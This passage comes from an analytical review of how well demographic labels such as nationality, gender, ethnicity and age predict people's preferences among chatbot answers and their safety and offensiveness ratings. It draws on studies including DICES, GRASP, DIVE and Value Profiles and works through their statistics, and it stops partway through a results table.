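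Small groups also inflate the distances. Jian and colleagues included groups as small as 11 people. Two groups of that size drawn at random from the same population will differ by about 0.1 on a question with four possible answers, and by more on questions with ten. This probably explains part of the 0.478. On a yes-or-no question, a divergence that large would mean that about 88% of people in one country say yes and 12% in the other, and countries seldom disagree that much across 160 questions. But the noise affects every attribute, so it can't explain the whole gap between country and gender.

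The comparison is therefore good evidence that country matters more than gender, age, education or income for answers to a values questionnaire. It doesn't show that country helps much in predicting an individual, which Jian and colleagues did not set out to show. The survey also differs from Zhang and colleagues' in two ways that favour nationality as a predictor. It covers 59 countries, from Ethiopia to the Netherlands, and it asks directly about religion, politics and morals.

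### Most variation in values lies within countries

Psychologists and management researchers have argued for decades about whether a country has a culture that its citizens share. Many of them rely on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist whose 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* gave each country a score on dimensions such as individualism. Researchers then treated these scores as descriptions of each citizen. *Does Country Equate with Culture* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) cites one study that measured managers' cultural background by their passports.

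Taras, Steel and Kirkman argue that country can stand in for culture only if values are similar within countries and differ between them. To test this, they combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. The remaining fifth is consistent with the 16% to 21% between-country share reported in Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country*.

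Other estimates are much lower. Hofstede wrote that nationality accounted for 4.2% of the variance in responses to his questions. According to Taras and colleagues, Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang reanalysed his data in 2005 and found a share of 1% to 7%. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), a critique of national culture scores, gives Gerhart and Fang's result as 2% to 4%.

| Estimate | What people answered | Share between countries |
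|---|---|---|
| Oyserman and colleagues (2002), cited in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* | Questions on individualism and collectivism | 1.2% |
| Hofstede (1980) | Survey questions about work | 4.2% |
| Gerhart and Fang (2005) | The same questions | 1–7% |
| Steel and Taras (2010) | Studies using Hofstede's framework | 10–30% |
| Taras and colleagues (2016) | 558 studies using Hofstede's framework | About 20% |
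| Calculated from Zhang and colleagues | Whether to pick a chatbot's default answer | 3% |

Averaging could account for much of the gap between 4% and 20%. Hofstede's 4.2% is for answers to single questions, whereas researchers usually measure a value by averaging answers to several questions, which removes some of the chance variation. If nationality explains 4.2% of the variance in single answers, and a person's answers to two questions about the same value correlate at 0.2, then averaging five such questions raises nationality's share to about 12% for the same people and countries. How researchers recruited people may also matter. If one study samples students in Japan and another samples managers in Mexico, the difference between students and managers can look like a difference between countries.

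A choice between chatbot answers is more like one question than an average of several, so the lower estimates are probably the better guide to how well nationality predicts it. The 3% calculated from the YouGov survey is in that lower range, but it comes from a different kind of question, and the agreement may be partly coincidence.

Hofstede replied to his critics that his scores describe nations and should not be applied to individuals. This is Robinson's distinction between area correlations and individual ones. The reply defends the scores but does not make them useful for predicting what one person will like. Taras and colleagues note that Hofstede derived his framework from a survey not designed to study culture, and that self-report questionnaires are a limited way to measure values. They justify using the same framework for their own estimate by noting that most research on culture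 since 1980 has used it. They suggest that occupation and social class may mark cultural boundaries better than national borders do.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, compared values across countries without using Hofstede's framework. They used three datasets that measure values differently and together cover about 169,000 people: a questionnaire for students and teachers in 67 countries, another for representative samples in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere rated autonomy, relationships with others and competence as important.

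Only conformity values, such as obedience, politeness and restraint, showed the pattern that Fischer and Schwartz expected of a shared culture, in which people within a country agree and countries differ. If this carries over to chatbots, nationality should predict preferences for deferential answers better than preferences for competent ones. No study described here has tested that.

These results are compatible with Jian and colleagues' findings, because country can separate people's values better than gender or age does even when at least four-fifths of the variation is within countries.

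### What else differs when the country changes

Comparisons between countries also change several things besides nationality, and each of them can make the measured difference too large or too small.

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' survey read professional translations of answers that a model had written in English, so a French participant who disliked an answer may have disliked the translation rather than the content. Psychologists check for this problem by testing whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in every language. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested a questionnaire in 32 language versions and found that it reliably measured 15 of 19 values in the vast majority of groups. Even a questionnaire developed by experts was not fully comparable across languages, and a quick translation of a chatbot's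 answer is unlikely to be more so.

Language also changes what the chatbot writes. Zhang and colleagues found that some models moved toward traditional and survival values when they answered in Hindi. A small Llama model's English introduction to a paper on Wikipedia mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi introduction emphasized that Wikipedia is free, neutral and saves time. A study that compared ratings from Indian and American users chatting in their own languages would therefore be comparing ratings of different answers.

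National habits in using rating scales can make nationality predict scores. These habits cancel out when a person chooses between answers to the same prompt, just as an individual's leniency does. That makes the YouGov survey more trustworthy on this point than studies that compare average scores across countries. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether such habits could explain their results and ruled this out.

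Samples from different countries may be more alike than the countries' populations, because online raters tend to be educated and connected, and educated people may differ less between countries than other people do. Hofstede's respondents all worked for IBM, which may partly explain his low estimate. Even representative samples can have this problem. Half of the Indian participants in the YouGov survey chose to read in English, although only about one Indian in ten reported speaking it in the 2011 census. The survey may therefore understate how much India differs from the United States. It could also overstate the difference if the Indians it reached differ from other Indians in ways unrelated to nationality.

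"Country" may mean where someone was born, where they live or which passport they hold. Taras and colleagues found researchers using all three as if they were equivalent. But a woman who was born in India, lives in Canada and has a British passport would be assigned to a different country under each definition. Mixing the definitions makes national groups less distinct and lowers the share of variation attributed to nationality. Birthplace may be the better guide to how she was brought up, and residence to the law she has to follow.

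### Where nationality should matter most

The best argument for using nationality as a predictor is that people in the same country share many institutions. Taras and colleagues reject country as a proxy for culture but give some reasons it might work. Schools, media, government and living costs are fairly uniform within a country, and for most of history people and information crossed borders slowly. They add that these reasons have been weakening as travel, migration and global media have grown, and that colonial powers drew many borders without regard to the people who lived there. Nigeria, for example, dates from 1914, when the British merged two colonies for administrative convenience.

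Nationality may predict what people want from a chatbot for three reasons. Laws differ, so the right advice about a tenancy or a prescription depends on the country. People want answers in their own language. And some subjects, such as blasphemy or alcohol, are taboo in some countries but ordinary in others.

The figures above are a weak test of this argument, because the YouGov survey used everyday prompts and left out a few in some countries where they did not carry over culturally, such as one about the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A low average can also hide a few prompts on which country is decisive. Suppose nationality explains 60% of the variance in choices on 5% of prompts and none on the rest. If all prompts have about the same variance, nationality explains 3% overall, which matches the figure calculated from the survey. A developer could then ignore nationality for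 most requests, but not for that 5%.

For law and language, though, nationality is a rough substitute for facts the developer can get directly. A French citizen renting a flat in Mumbai needs information about Indian tenancy law, and the developer can see which language she writes in. Neither the relevant law nor the language is really a matter of taste. An answer that cites the wrong country's law is a mistake even if she prefers it.

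Taboo subjects are the harder case because they do involve taste, and Fischer and Schwartz's result on conformity suggests that people within a country may share norms about them to an unusual degree. But norms about what people say to each other may not determine what they want to read in private. Someone who can't ask her family about contraception may want a franker answer from a chatbot than someone who can. To test this, researchers would have to show people in several countries the same questions on taboo subjects and have them choose among answers that range from a refusal to frank advice.

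## Safety and offensiveness judgments: where group differences depend on the content

Taboo subjects are one example of a wider pattern in which groups agree about most content but disagree sharply about a small part of it. Average ratings hide this pattern. In the invented ratings below, two groups score five chatbot answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). For simplicity, members of the same group all give a particular answer the same score.

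| Chatbot answer | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| A pancake recipe | 1 | 1 |
| Directions for picking a lock | 3 | 3 |
| An insult aimed at the user | 4 | 4 |
| A joke about Group X | 5 | 2 |
| A joke about Group Y | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

A regression with no group-by-item interaction, like Hu and Collier's, would estimate a group effect of exactly zero. But that interaction accounts for 0.9 of the 2.0 variance in these scores, or 45%, all from the two jokes. A developer who knows a rater's group can predict her reaction to the jokes perfectly, but not how strict she is in general.

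Adding 95 answers on which the groups agree would reduce the interaction to about 2% of the variance. To find items like the jokes in a real dataset, researchers need content that might divide the groups and enough raters from each group for every item.

### A hundred raters per conversation

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports between 60 and 123 ratings per conversation, while most annotation projects collect three to five per item. In the conversations, people had tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters in the United States and India judged 990 of them, and each of 123 Americans in a separate pool judged another 350. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in this pool from each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They discarded 19 of its raters for careless work, which left 104.

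The Americans answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the researchers recorded that rater's label as "unsafe". Just over 60% of the labels were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports how 104 raters judged a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user gets back. Of these raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. If the two groups were equal in size, race would explain about 12% of the variance in their judgments, and the best guess for a new rater would depend on that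 rater's race. Gender would explain only 0.4%, since 61% of women and 55% of men called the conversation unsafe.

Researchers could not have detected the racial gap with five raters, of whom perhaps one was Black. With 23 Black and 25 white raters, the standard error of a gap is about 14 points, so a 34-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which is still thin evidence for any one conversation. If Black and white raters had identical views, about six of the 350 conversations would show a gap that large by chance, and Homan and colleagues picked this one as an illustration. For researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in a single conversation, the true gap would have to be about 40 points.

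### Gender and ethnicity in combination

Homan and colleagues pooled the judgments from both sets of conversations, about 101,000 by 252 raters, and analysed them with Bayesian multilevel models. These models have a term for each demographic attribute, as an ordinary regression does, plus a term for each rater and each conversation. Because they are Bayesian, they give a probability for each effect, such as an 89% chance that women are stricter than men.

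In one version of the model, the effects of ethnicity, gender, age and education simply add up. In another, the effect of ethnicity can depend on the other attributes, which researchers call intersectionality. Taken singly, gender and most ethnic categories had weak or uncertain effects. Age had a clearer one, with younger raters calling more conversations unsafe. (One passage of the paper states the reverse, but the coefficients and the discussion support this direction.)

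The differences between combinations of gender and ethnicity were more striking. The model's estimates are shifts along a bell curve, so the table below converts them into probabilities. For a conversation that a typical white man has a 33% chance of calling unsafe, it gives the chance that typical raters of the same age and education in other groups would call it unsafe.

| Ethnicity | Men | Women |
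|---|---|---|
| White | 33% | 42% |
| East Asian | 28% | 14% |
| South Asian | 42% | 69% |

White women are stricter than white men by 9 points, but East Asian women are more lenient than East Asian men by 14. Pooling the ethnic groups partly cancels these differences, which is one reason gender looks weak on its own. The model gives a 99% probability that women's strictness relative to men's is lower among East Asian raters than among white raters, and a 94% probability that it is higher among South Asian raters. The South Asian figures may partly reflect country, because the project recruited some raters in India and the model has no separate term for location.

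The model also estimates how much people in the same group differ. Raters' overall strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.8 on the bell-curve scale. This figure assumes that the paper's tables list the exponentials of the standard deviations, which seems likely because only that reading roughly reproduces the paper's R² values. For the conversation in the table, about one in six white men has a more than 64% chance of calling it unsafe, and another one in six has a less than 11% chance. The range within this group is about as wide as the gap between East Asian and South Asian women, the two groups furthest apart.

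In the version with no demographic terms, differences between conversations account for about 32% of the variance and differences in raters' strictness for about 28%. The other 40% is a mix of chance and each rater's reactions to particular conversations.

The paper's marginal R² of 0.28 to 0.30 can't be compared directly with Hu and Collier's largest figure, 10.6%, because it includes variance explained by the round of data collection. Each of the three rounds had mostly different raters, and the third also used different conversations from the first two. The R² also seems to omit variation between raters and between conversations from its denominator. If so, demographics and collection round together explain only about a seventh of the total variance.

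Letting ethnicity interact with the other attributes hardly improved the predictions. Marginal R² rose from 0.281 to 0.297, and conditional R² stayed at 0.604. Homan and colleagues say the two versions predict about equally well, but value the one with interactions for showing how the attributes combine.

### Agreement within a group and across groups

A group may be strict on average while its members disagree about which conversations are unsafe. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore measured whether members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Their measure of agreement corrects for chance:

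agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The Group Association Index, or GAI, is a ratio of two such figures:

GAI = agreement among members / agreement between members and outsiders

Suppose half of all labels are "unsafe", so two labels drawn at random differ half the time. If two members of a group differ on 30% of conversations, their agreement is 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 0.40. If a member and an outsider differ on 35%, their agreement is 0.30. The GAI is the ratio of the two, 0.40/0.30, or 1.33. A GAI of 1 means that members agree with one another only as much as they agree with outsiders.

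To test whether an index value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the index each time. Each shuffle kept all of a person's ratings together, so the test didn't treat them as independent evidence.

On the 350 American conversations, no age group and neither gender had a GAI significantly different from 1. Among ethnic groups, only Latino raters did (1.14). Of the ten combinations of ethnicity and gender, five did:

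- white men, 1.26
- Latina women, 1.20
- Black women, 1.13
- white women, 0.75
- Asian women, 0.54

The last figure means that an outsider's ratings are a better guide to an Asian woman's judgments than another Asian woman's ratings are.

White men's cohesion comes from answering "safe" more often, by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one overall. Ignoring "unsure" answers, two white men gave different labels to about 29% of the conversations, while a white man and a rater from another group differed on about 34%. White men, the most cohesive group in the data, therefore agreed with each other about 5 percentage points more often than with other raters.

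Prabhakaran and colleagues also applied the index to D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media comments. Region mattered more in this dataset. North Americans (1.31), sub-Saharan Africans (1.36) and Western Europeans (1.22) were significantly more cohesive after a correction for the number of tests. Raters from the Indian cultural sphere (1.04) and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries, 1.00) were not significantly more cohesive.

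Because the GAI is a ratio, it can be large even when agreement is low both within and outside the group. Raters over 50 from the Sinosphere had the study's highest GAI, 2.2, but their agreement was only 0.14 with one another and 0.06 with other people. For North Americans, the two figures were 0.14 and 0.11. As with the intraclass correlations discussed earlier, the difference between the two figures measures how much the demographic label adds, and it is small for both groups.

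### Content about the rater's own group

Several of these results fit the idea that a rater's group matters most when the content is about that group. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) designed the study in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* around this idea. They formed three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. All three pools rated the same online comments, many of which mentioned these groups, for toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

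The pool a rater belonged to was a statistically significant predictor of how they rated comments related to identity, though Goyal and colleagues describe the disagreements as nuanced. They had expected differences in both directions, because outsiders may miss an insult that members recognize, or take offence at a phrase that members use among themselves. In the table of jokes, such differences would lower a group's scores on some items about itself and raise them on others, so even an average of only those items could hide the differences.

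The design probably understates the differences, because the screening taught everyone a shared standard. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly, and they saw explanations for the ones they got wrong. However, the researchers left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the screening so that they would not dictate the answers in the cases they wanted to study.

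For images, the best evidence comes from Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*. Their dataset, DIVE, pairs 1,000 prompts with images an AI made from them. They chose pairs that trained safety raters had disagreed about, and recruited 637 people in 30 roughly equal groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images, both for how harmful they found the image and for how harmful they thought others would find it.

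Rastogi and colleagues report small average differences between demographic groups, although they conclude that demographics are a "crucial proxy" for viewpoints. They measure each difference as the chance that a random member of one group gives a higher harm score than a random member of another, where 50% means no difference. The last two columns show the explained variance, calculated from these chances with the earlier formula for two equal groups.

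| Comparison | Chance of higher score, harm to self | Chance of higher score, harm to others | Variance explained, self | Variance explained, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 55% | 52% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Black against white raters | 57% | 53% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Generation Z (18–27) against Generation X (44 and over) | 50.3% | 50.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

People from different groups agree more about what is harmful in general, as measured by their guesses about what others would find harmful, than about what bothers them personally. Company safety guidelines usually require raters to judge harm in general, and demographic labels explain almost none of the variation in those judgments on average.

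These are averages over all 1,000 images, so they can hide disagreement about a few, as in the table of jokes. Rastogi and colleagues report that differences between groups depend on whether the image is violent, sexually explicit or biased. But each of the 30 combinations supplied only about one rating per image, so each image has roughly six Black and six white raters. DIVE is therefore better suited to comparing groups across a category of images than to finding the single image that divides them.

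### Do the combinations replicate?

DIVE also reports the GAI, so it offers a rough test of the American results in *GRASP*. An earlier study of AI-made images, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), likewise found little cohesion in broad groups such as women, and more in combinations such as women of a particular ethnicity. DIVE supports that general claim, since Black members of Generation Z (1.39) and Black millennials (1.30) were the most cohesive groups in its data. The earlier findings about specific combinations of ethnicity and gender mostly don't replicate in DIVE.

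| Group | Raters in the chatbot study | GAI, chatbot conversations | GAI, images (DIVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| White women | 16 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Black men | 7 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Black women | 16 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Latino men | 10 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Latina women | 12 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Asian men | 12 | 1.02 | 1.02 (South), 0.91 (East) |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.54 | 1.15 (South), 1.05 (East) |

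Only Black women score about the same in both studies and significantly above 1 in each. White men were the most cohesive group in the chatbot study but did not stand out in DIVE, which has about 64 of them. White women and Asian women score well below 1 in the chatbot study and above 1 in DIVE. The studies use different material and rating scales, so a real difference between conversations and images could explain some of this, but chance in very small groups is the simpler explanation.

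### Too few people, too many tests

The 36,400 usable ratings of the 350 American conversations come from only 104 people, and the precision of a comparison between groups' averages depends mainly on the number of people. If these raters vary in strictness as much as Homan and colleagues estimate, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between Black and white raters only if it were at least as large as 33% versus 59% on a typical conversation. They would miss a real 15-point gap more often than they would find it, and adding a thousand conversations would hardly help.

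Combining demographic attributes divides the raters into even smaller groups. The American pool, for example, contains only two white millennials. Homan and colleagues estimated that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were three times as likely as comparable white raters to call content unsafe, but the plausible range ran from 0.8 to nearly 16 times, and the whole dataset has only ten Indigenous raters. When a group is that small, only a very large apparent effect can reach statistical significance, so significant effects are likely to be exaggerated.

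Testing many groups is another source of false findings. Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated the GAI for 20 groups in the American data. Their test counts only the shuffles that fall on the same side as the real value, so about 10% of groups, or two of the 20, would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Six did, so some of the differences are probably real. But only the result for white men, a group of nine people, remained significant after the correction for multiple tests. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

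They also propose choosing which attributes to recruit raters by, based on the highest GAI that any group within each attribute reaches. This favours attributes that split raters into many small groups, because small groups give noisy estimates and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be high. This may partly explain why ethnicity combined with gender scored higher than ethnicity alone in the American data.

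Group differences that depend on content are easier to detect than differences in average strictness, because subtracting each person's judgments of harmless conversations from their judgments of harmful ones cancels out strictness. Homan and colleagues also estimate that people differ much less in how strongly they respond to the degree of harm than in how strict they are, with standard deviations of about 0.2 and 0.8 on the bell-curve scale. As a result, even ten Indigenous raters provide some evidence. Their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when experts considered it extreme, while the chance for white raters rose by only 11 percentage points. The model gives a 99% probability that Indigenous raters respond more strongly, though ten people can't represent Indigenous Americans.

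### When a label carries information

The evidence favours using a demographic label when the content refers to something that members of the group have experienced and others mostly have not. A developer can often recognize such content from the text alone, and 22% of the 350 American conversations were about race. For these, considering how members of the groups concerned judge a reply can change the verdict. For example, 70% of Black raters called the lynching reply unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters, so the majority verdict is unsafe among Black raters and safe among white raters. Knowing that a user is Black is still an unreliable guide to that user's judgment, since 30% of Black raters didn't call the reply unsafe.

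The case for using a demographic label is weaker when the content has no connection to the rater's group, as in a conversation about medicine. Gender alone made little difference on average in these studies, and the results for age conflict. Homan and colleagues found that younger raters called clearly more chatbot conversations unsafe, while the age groups in DIVE gave almost the same harm scores. The differences these studies found probably overstate what a developer would see in everyday use, because people wrote the DICES conversations to provoke the chatbot, and Rastogi and colleagues picked images that had already divided trained raters.

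Whether raters are experts or ordinary people can matter more than their demographic mix. In the 350 American conversations, company experts disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34%, nearly always because the experts judged a conversation unsafe and the crowd judged it safe. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns* found the opposite for images. Its demographically varied raters judged about a quarter of the images that most experts had considered safe to be unsafe, particularly those reflecting social biases.

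## Predicting a new person: group label against the person's own record

Hu and Collier measured how well raters' attributes fit ratings that their regression had already seen. A developer who has only a new user's sign-up form faces a harder task, predicting the preferences of someone whose ratings nobody has collected. Researchers can test this by training a model on some raters and having it predict other raters' ratings from their demographic attributes. If the attributes are informative, this model should do better than one that reads only the text. To judge how much the attributes help, researchers can also compare it with a model that knows which rater it is predicting and a model that has seen some of that person's past ratings.

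### Splitting the ratings by item or by rater

Every such test holds back some of the ratings, and the result depends on which ones. In a split by item, the model trains on people's ratings of some texts and predicts the same people's ratings of other texts. In a split by rater, it trains on some people's ratings and predicts the ratings of people who are not in the training data.

Suppose Ana is the only 34-year-old Brazilian Catholic woman in a dataset. In a split by item, the model is trained on her ratings of 40 answers, each paired with her profile, and learns to associate that profile with high scores for religious replies. It then predicts her ratings of ten more answers well. The model has learned only Ana's tastes, although the improvement seems to come from demographics. If it is later used for Beatriz, who has the same profile, it will predict Ana's tastes for her.

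A split by rater exposes this mistake, because a profile helps there only if what the model learned from some members of a group is true of others. A split by item can show how well a model learns the habits of raters it was trained on, but not whether it has learned anything about groups.

### Five tasks and 2,614 raters

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran both splits on the same data. They combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings, all by Americans. The safety ratings come from DICES and cover 350 chatbot conversations, and the offensiveness and politeness ratings come from POPQUORN.

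| What people judged | Texts | Raters | Ratings per rater | Raters held out for testing in the split by rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 48 | 53 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 50 | 53 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 50 | 102 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 350 | 25 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 41 | 297 |

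The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with a reward-model output layer to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. One version received only the text. A second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, a third received the text and an arbitrary ID number for the rater, and a fourth received the text, the attributes and the ID number. Because training results vary by chance, they trained each version 30 times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

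The score, macro F1, rates the model separately on each possible answer, such as "not polite at all", and averages the results with equal weight. Each answer's rating combines how often the model is right when it predicts that answer with the share of real cases it finds. The equal weighting keeps a model from scoring well by always guessing the most common answer.

In the split by item, adding the four attributes improved predictions on all five tasks, but adding the rater's ID number improved them far more. Once the model had the ID number, the attributes made no substantial difference. In the split by rater, the gains from the attributes were negligible. The ID number didn't help there either, as the researchers expected, because the model hadn't seen the new raters' numbers in training.

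The second result is also relevant to the main weakness of Hu and Collier's regression, which is that it can't represent a group reacting differently to different texts. A language model that reads the profile and the text together can represent such reactions. The offensiveness task uses the same source as the comment about women's studies that split younger and older raters. If such reactions were common and regular enough for the model to learn, they should have improved its predictions for new raters.

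### A rare profile works as a name

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that, when the data were split by item, the model was using unusual profiles to recognise individual raters. Two genders, eight age bands, four races and three levels of education make 192 combinations, and the intimacy task has only 261 raters. Raters are also spread very unevenly across the combinations. In the politeness data, 24 raters are white women in their sixties with a college degree, but only one is an Asian man aged 35–39 with a graduate degree, so the model can identify him from his profile.

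To check whether the model had learned how groups rate texts, the researchers compared raters with a unique combination of attributes to raters with the most common combinations. Adding attributes helped most for raters with unique profiles and did not consistently help for those with common ones. If the model had learned how women or graduates rate texts, it should also have improved for the common profiles, for which it had the most data.

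The paper mentions another possible explanation: people with rare profiles may have had experiences that shape their ratings more strongly. The split by rater weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. A new Asian man with a graduate degree shares most of his attributes with somebody in the training data, yet including attributes did not improve the model's predictions for new raters. But few new raters would match a rare profile exactly, so the test provides little evidence about effects that depend on the whole combination.

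The researchers sorted the texts by how much raters disagreed and compared the predicted spread of ratings with the real one. On texts with more disagreement, the prediction was closest when the model had the raters' numbers. Information about the raters mattered much less on texts where most people agreed.

### How far the null result goes

Splitting the data by rater is the right test, but it can miss real group differences when there are few raters. The offensiveness task had 183 training raters. If half of them are women, and women's average ratings exceed men's by 0.2 of a standard deviation, the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, which is too small for any method to learn reliably. The sentiment task had 1,036 training raters, so its null result is better evidence.

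The 30 seeds vary the training, but the paper lists only one division of the raters, so its narrow confidence intervals don't seem to cover the uncertainty from which 25 people happened to be in the safety test. That division also lists 123 safety raters, although the dataset's creators had discarded 19 of them for careless work. Someone who clicks "safe" every time is easy to predict from their ID number, so careless raters may have made ID numbers look more useful on this task than they are.

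The profiles contain no information about politics, religion or attitudes, so the result applies to facts a company could get from an ordinary account. A smaller check with another model, Mistral 7B, reproduced the pattern on two of the tasks, but only for the split by item.

### Why three earlier studies disagreed

Three earlier studies reached different conclusions from the same dataset, in which Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 Americans rate the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments. Most raters judged about 20 comments each on a scale from 0 to 4.

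Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that predicts how each rater would judge a new comment. A moderator chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury, such as six women and six men, and the system reports the verdict that such juries would typically reach. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted individual ratings to find comments that offend the group they target even though most raters see no problem. They used raters' demographics and answers to a short survey, including which kinds of sites they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem.

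Both teams reported the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and the actual rating.

| What the model knew | *Jury Learning* | Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Text and demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Text and rater's identity | Not tested | 0.92 |
| Text, demographics and identity | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Text, demographics and survey | Not tested | 0.69 |
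| Text, demographics, survey and identity | Not tested | 0.74 |

In both studies, demographics reduced the prediction error by about 10%. Adding each annotator's individual identity cut the error by another quarter in *Jury Learning* but worsened predictions in the study by Fleisig and colleagues.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, found that demographics did not significantly improve predictions from a model already trained on each person's own ratings. They gave each of 5,002 sampled raters a separate output layer, trained on that person's ratings. They then added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they retrained the model with raters shuffled at random among the groups. For men, macro F1 was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women,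 it was 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences between the three versions was significant for any group.

The studies conflict partly because they make different comparisons. The 2023 study by Orlikowski's team tests whether a group label improves predictions for a person whose ratings the model already has, about 17 per rater in training. The other two test whether the label helps a model that otherwise has only the text. Both results can be right, because a person's own ratings already reflect whatever she shares with her group.

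The studies probably disagree about whether a rater's identity helps because their models received it in different ways. *Jury Learning* gives each rater a list of numbers that training adjusts, as a film recommender does for each viewer. Fleisig and colleagues put an ID in their language model's input text, and they suspect that such a model makes poor use of an arbitrary code. The input format can't be the whole reason, since *Beyond Demographics* also put an ID in the text and found that it helped greatly. But that study used a much larger model and had at least twice as many ratings from each rater.

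The dataset Fleisig's team used also had no real IDs, so the researchers assigned one to each distinct set of answers to the demographic and survey questions. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one rater. The model given all the answers could therefore use them as a hidden identifier for nearly every rater, and the test comments came from people who also appeared in training.

The size of the improvement supports the same conclusion. Cutting the error from 0.88 to 0.69 would explain nearly 40% of the variance left after accounting for the text, if squared errors shrank in proportion. Hu and Collier's regression on this dataset explained 14% of it, even with attitudes and behaviour included. Recognising individuals could easily account for the difference.

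Some of the gain is still likely to be real. A model given only a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as one given full demographics. On average, 31 raters shared each combination of those answers, too many for the model to identify most of them individually. The opinion on toxic posts is close to the judgment being predicted, and it predicted ratings better on its own than any other single fact.

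However, the training runs were noisy. The model given only a rater's gender had an error of 1.0, compared with 0.88 for the model given no information about the rater. Adding gender should not raise the error even if it doesn't help, so chance in training can apparently change the error by about 0.1, which is as much as demographic information reduced it.

None of these three studies held out raters. They measure how well a model predicts the preferences of people already in its training data, so they can't show how much a profile helps predict a new person's preferences.

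### What one past rating is worth

A developer usually meets strangers one at a time and gets to know them, so the useful comparison is between a group label and a short record. The invented dataset from earlier, with a total variance of 400, gives an idea of what to expect. Group labels explain 12 units of it. One past rating shows how lenient a person is, though imprecisely, because it also reflects her taste in that item and chance. If L is the variance in leniency and N is the rest of the variance that doesn't come from the items, the average of n past ratings explains

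L² / (L + N/n)

Here L is 52, with 4 between groups and 48 within them, and N is 188. One past rating explains about 11 units, nearly as much as the group label. Five ratings explain 30 units, and 20 explain 44. The calculation assumes that the developer knows each item's average score. It counts only leniency and ignores what past ratings reveal about a person's tastes.

### Value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared group labels with a person's own record using data from real people. They randomly split the raters in each of six datasets into halves for training and testing, and did this five times. They used some of each test rater's ratings as that person's record and had the model predict the rest.

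The model received the person's record in two forms: the raw list of past ratings, and a value profile, which is a short description of the person's values that a language model writes from those ratings. One profile from the DICES data begins "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior; Focus on intent rather than impact". A second model, trained on the other half of the raters, takes the profile and a new item and outputs a probability for each possible answer.

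The researchers measured how much each kind of information helps by the drop in the model's surprise. If the model gives probability p to the answer that the person actually chose, its surprise is −ln(p). Usable information is the average surprise of a model that knows nothing about the rater, minus the average surprise of one that does, in units called nats:

usable information = average of −ln(p without information) − average of −ln(p with information)

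If a model without information gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 and a model with it gives 0.60, the usable information is the difference in their log losses, 0.69 − 0.51, or 0.18 nats. All the test raters are new, so memorising people doesn't improve a model's score. Each cell below gives the share of answers predicted correctly, with the usable information in brackets.

| What people judged | Nothing known | Demographics | Value profile | Past ratings |
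|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in an American opinion survey (OpinionQA) | 52.0% | 61.0% (0.128) | 60.3% (0.117) | 62.3% (0.158) |
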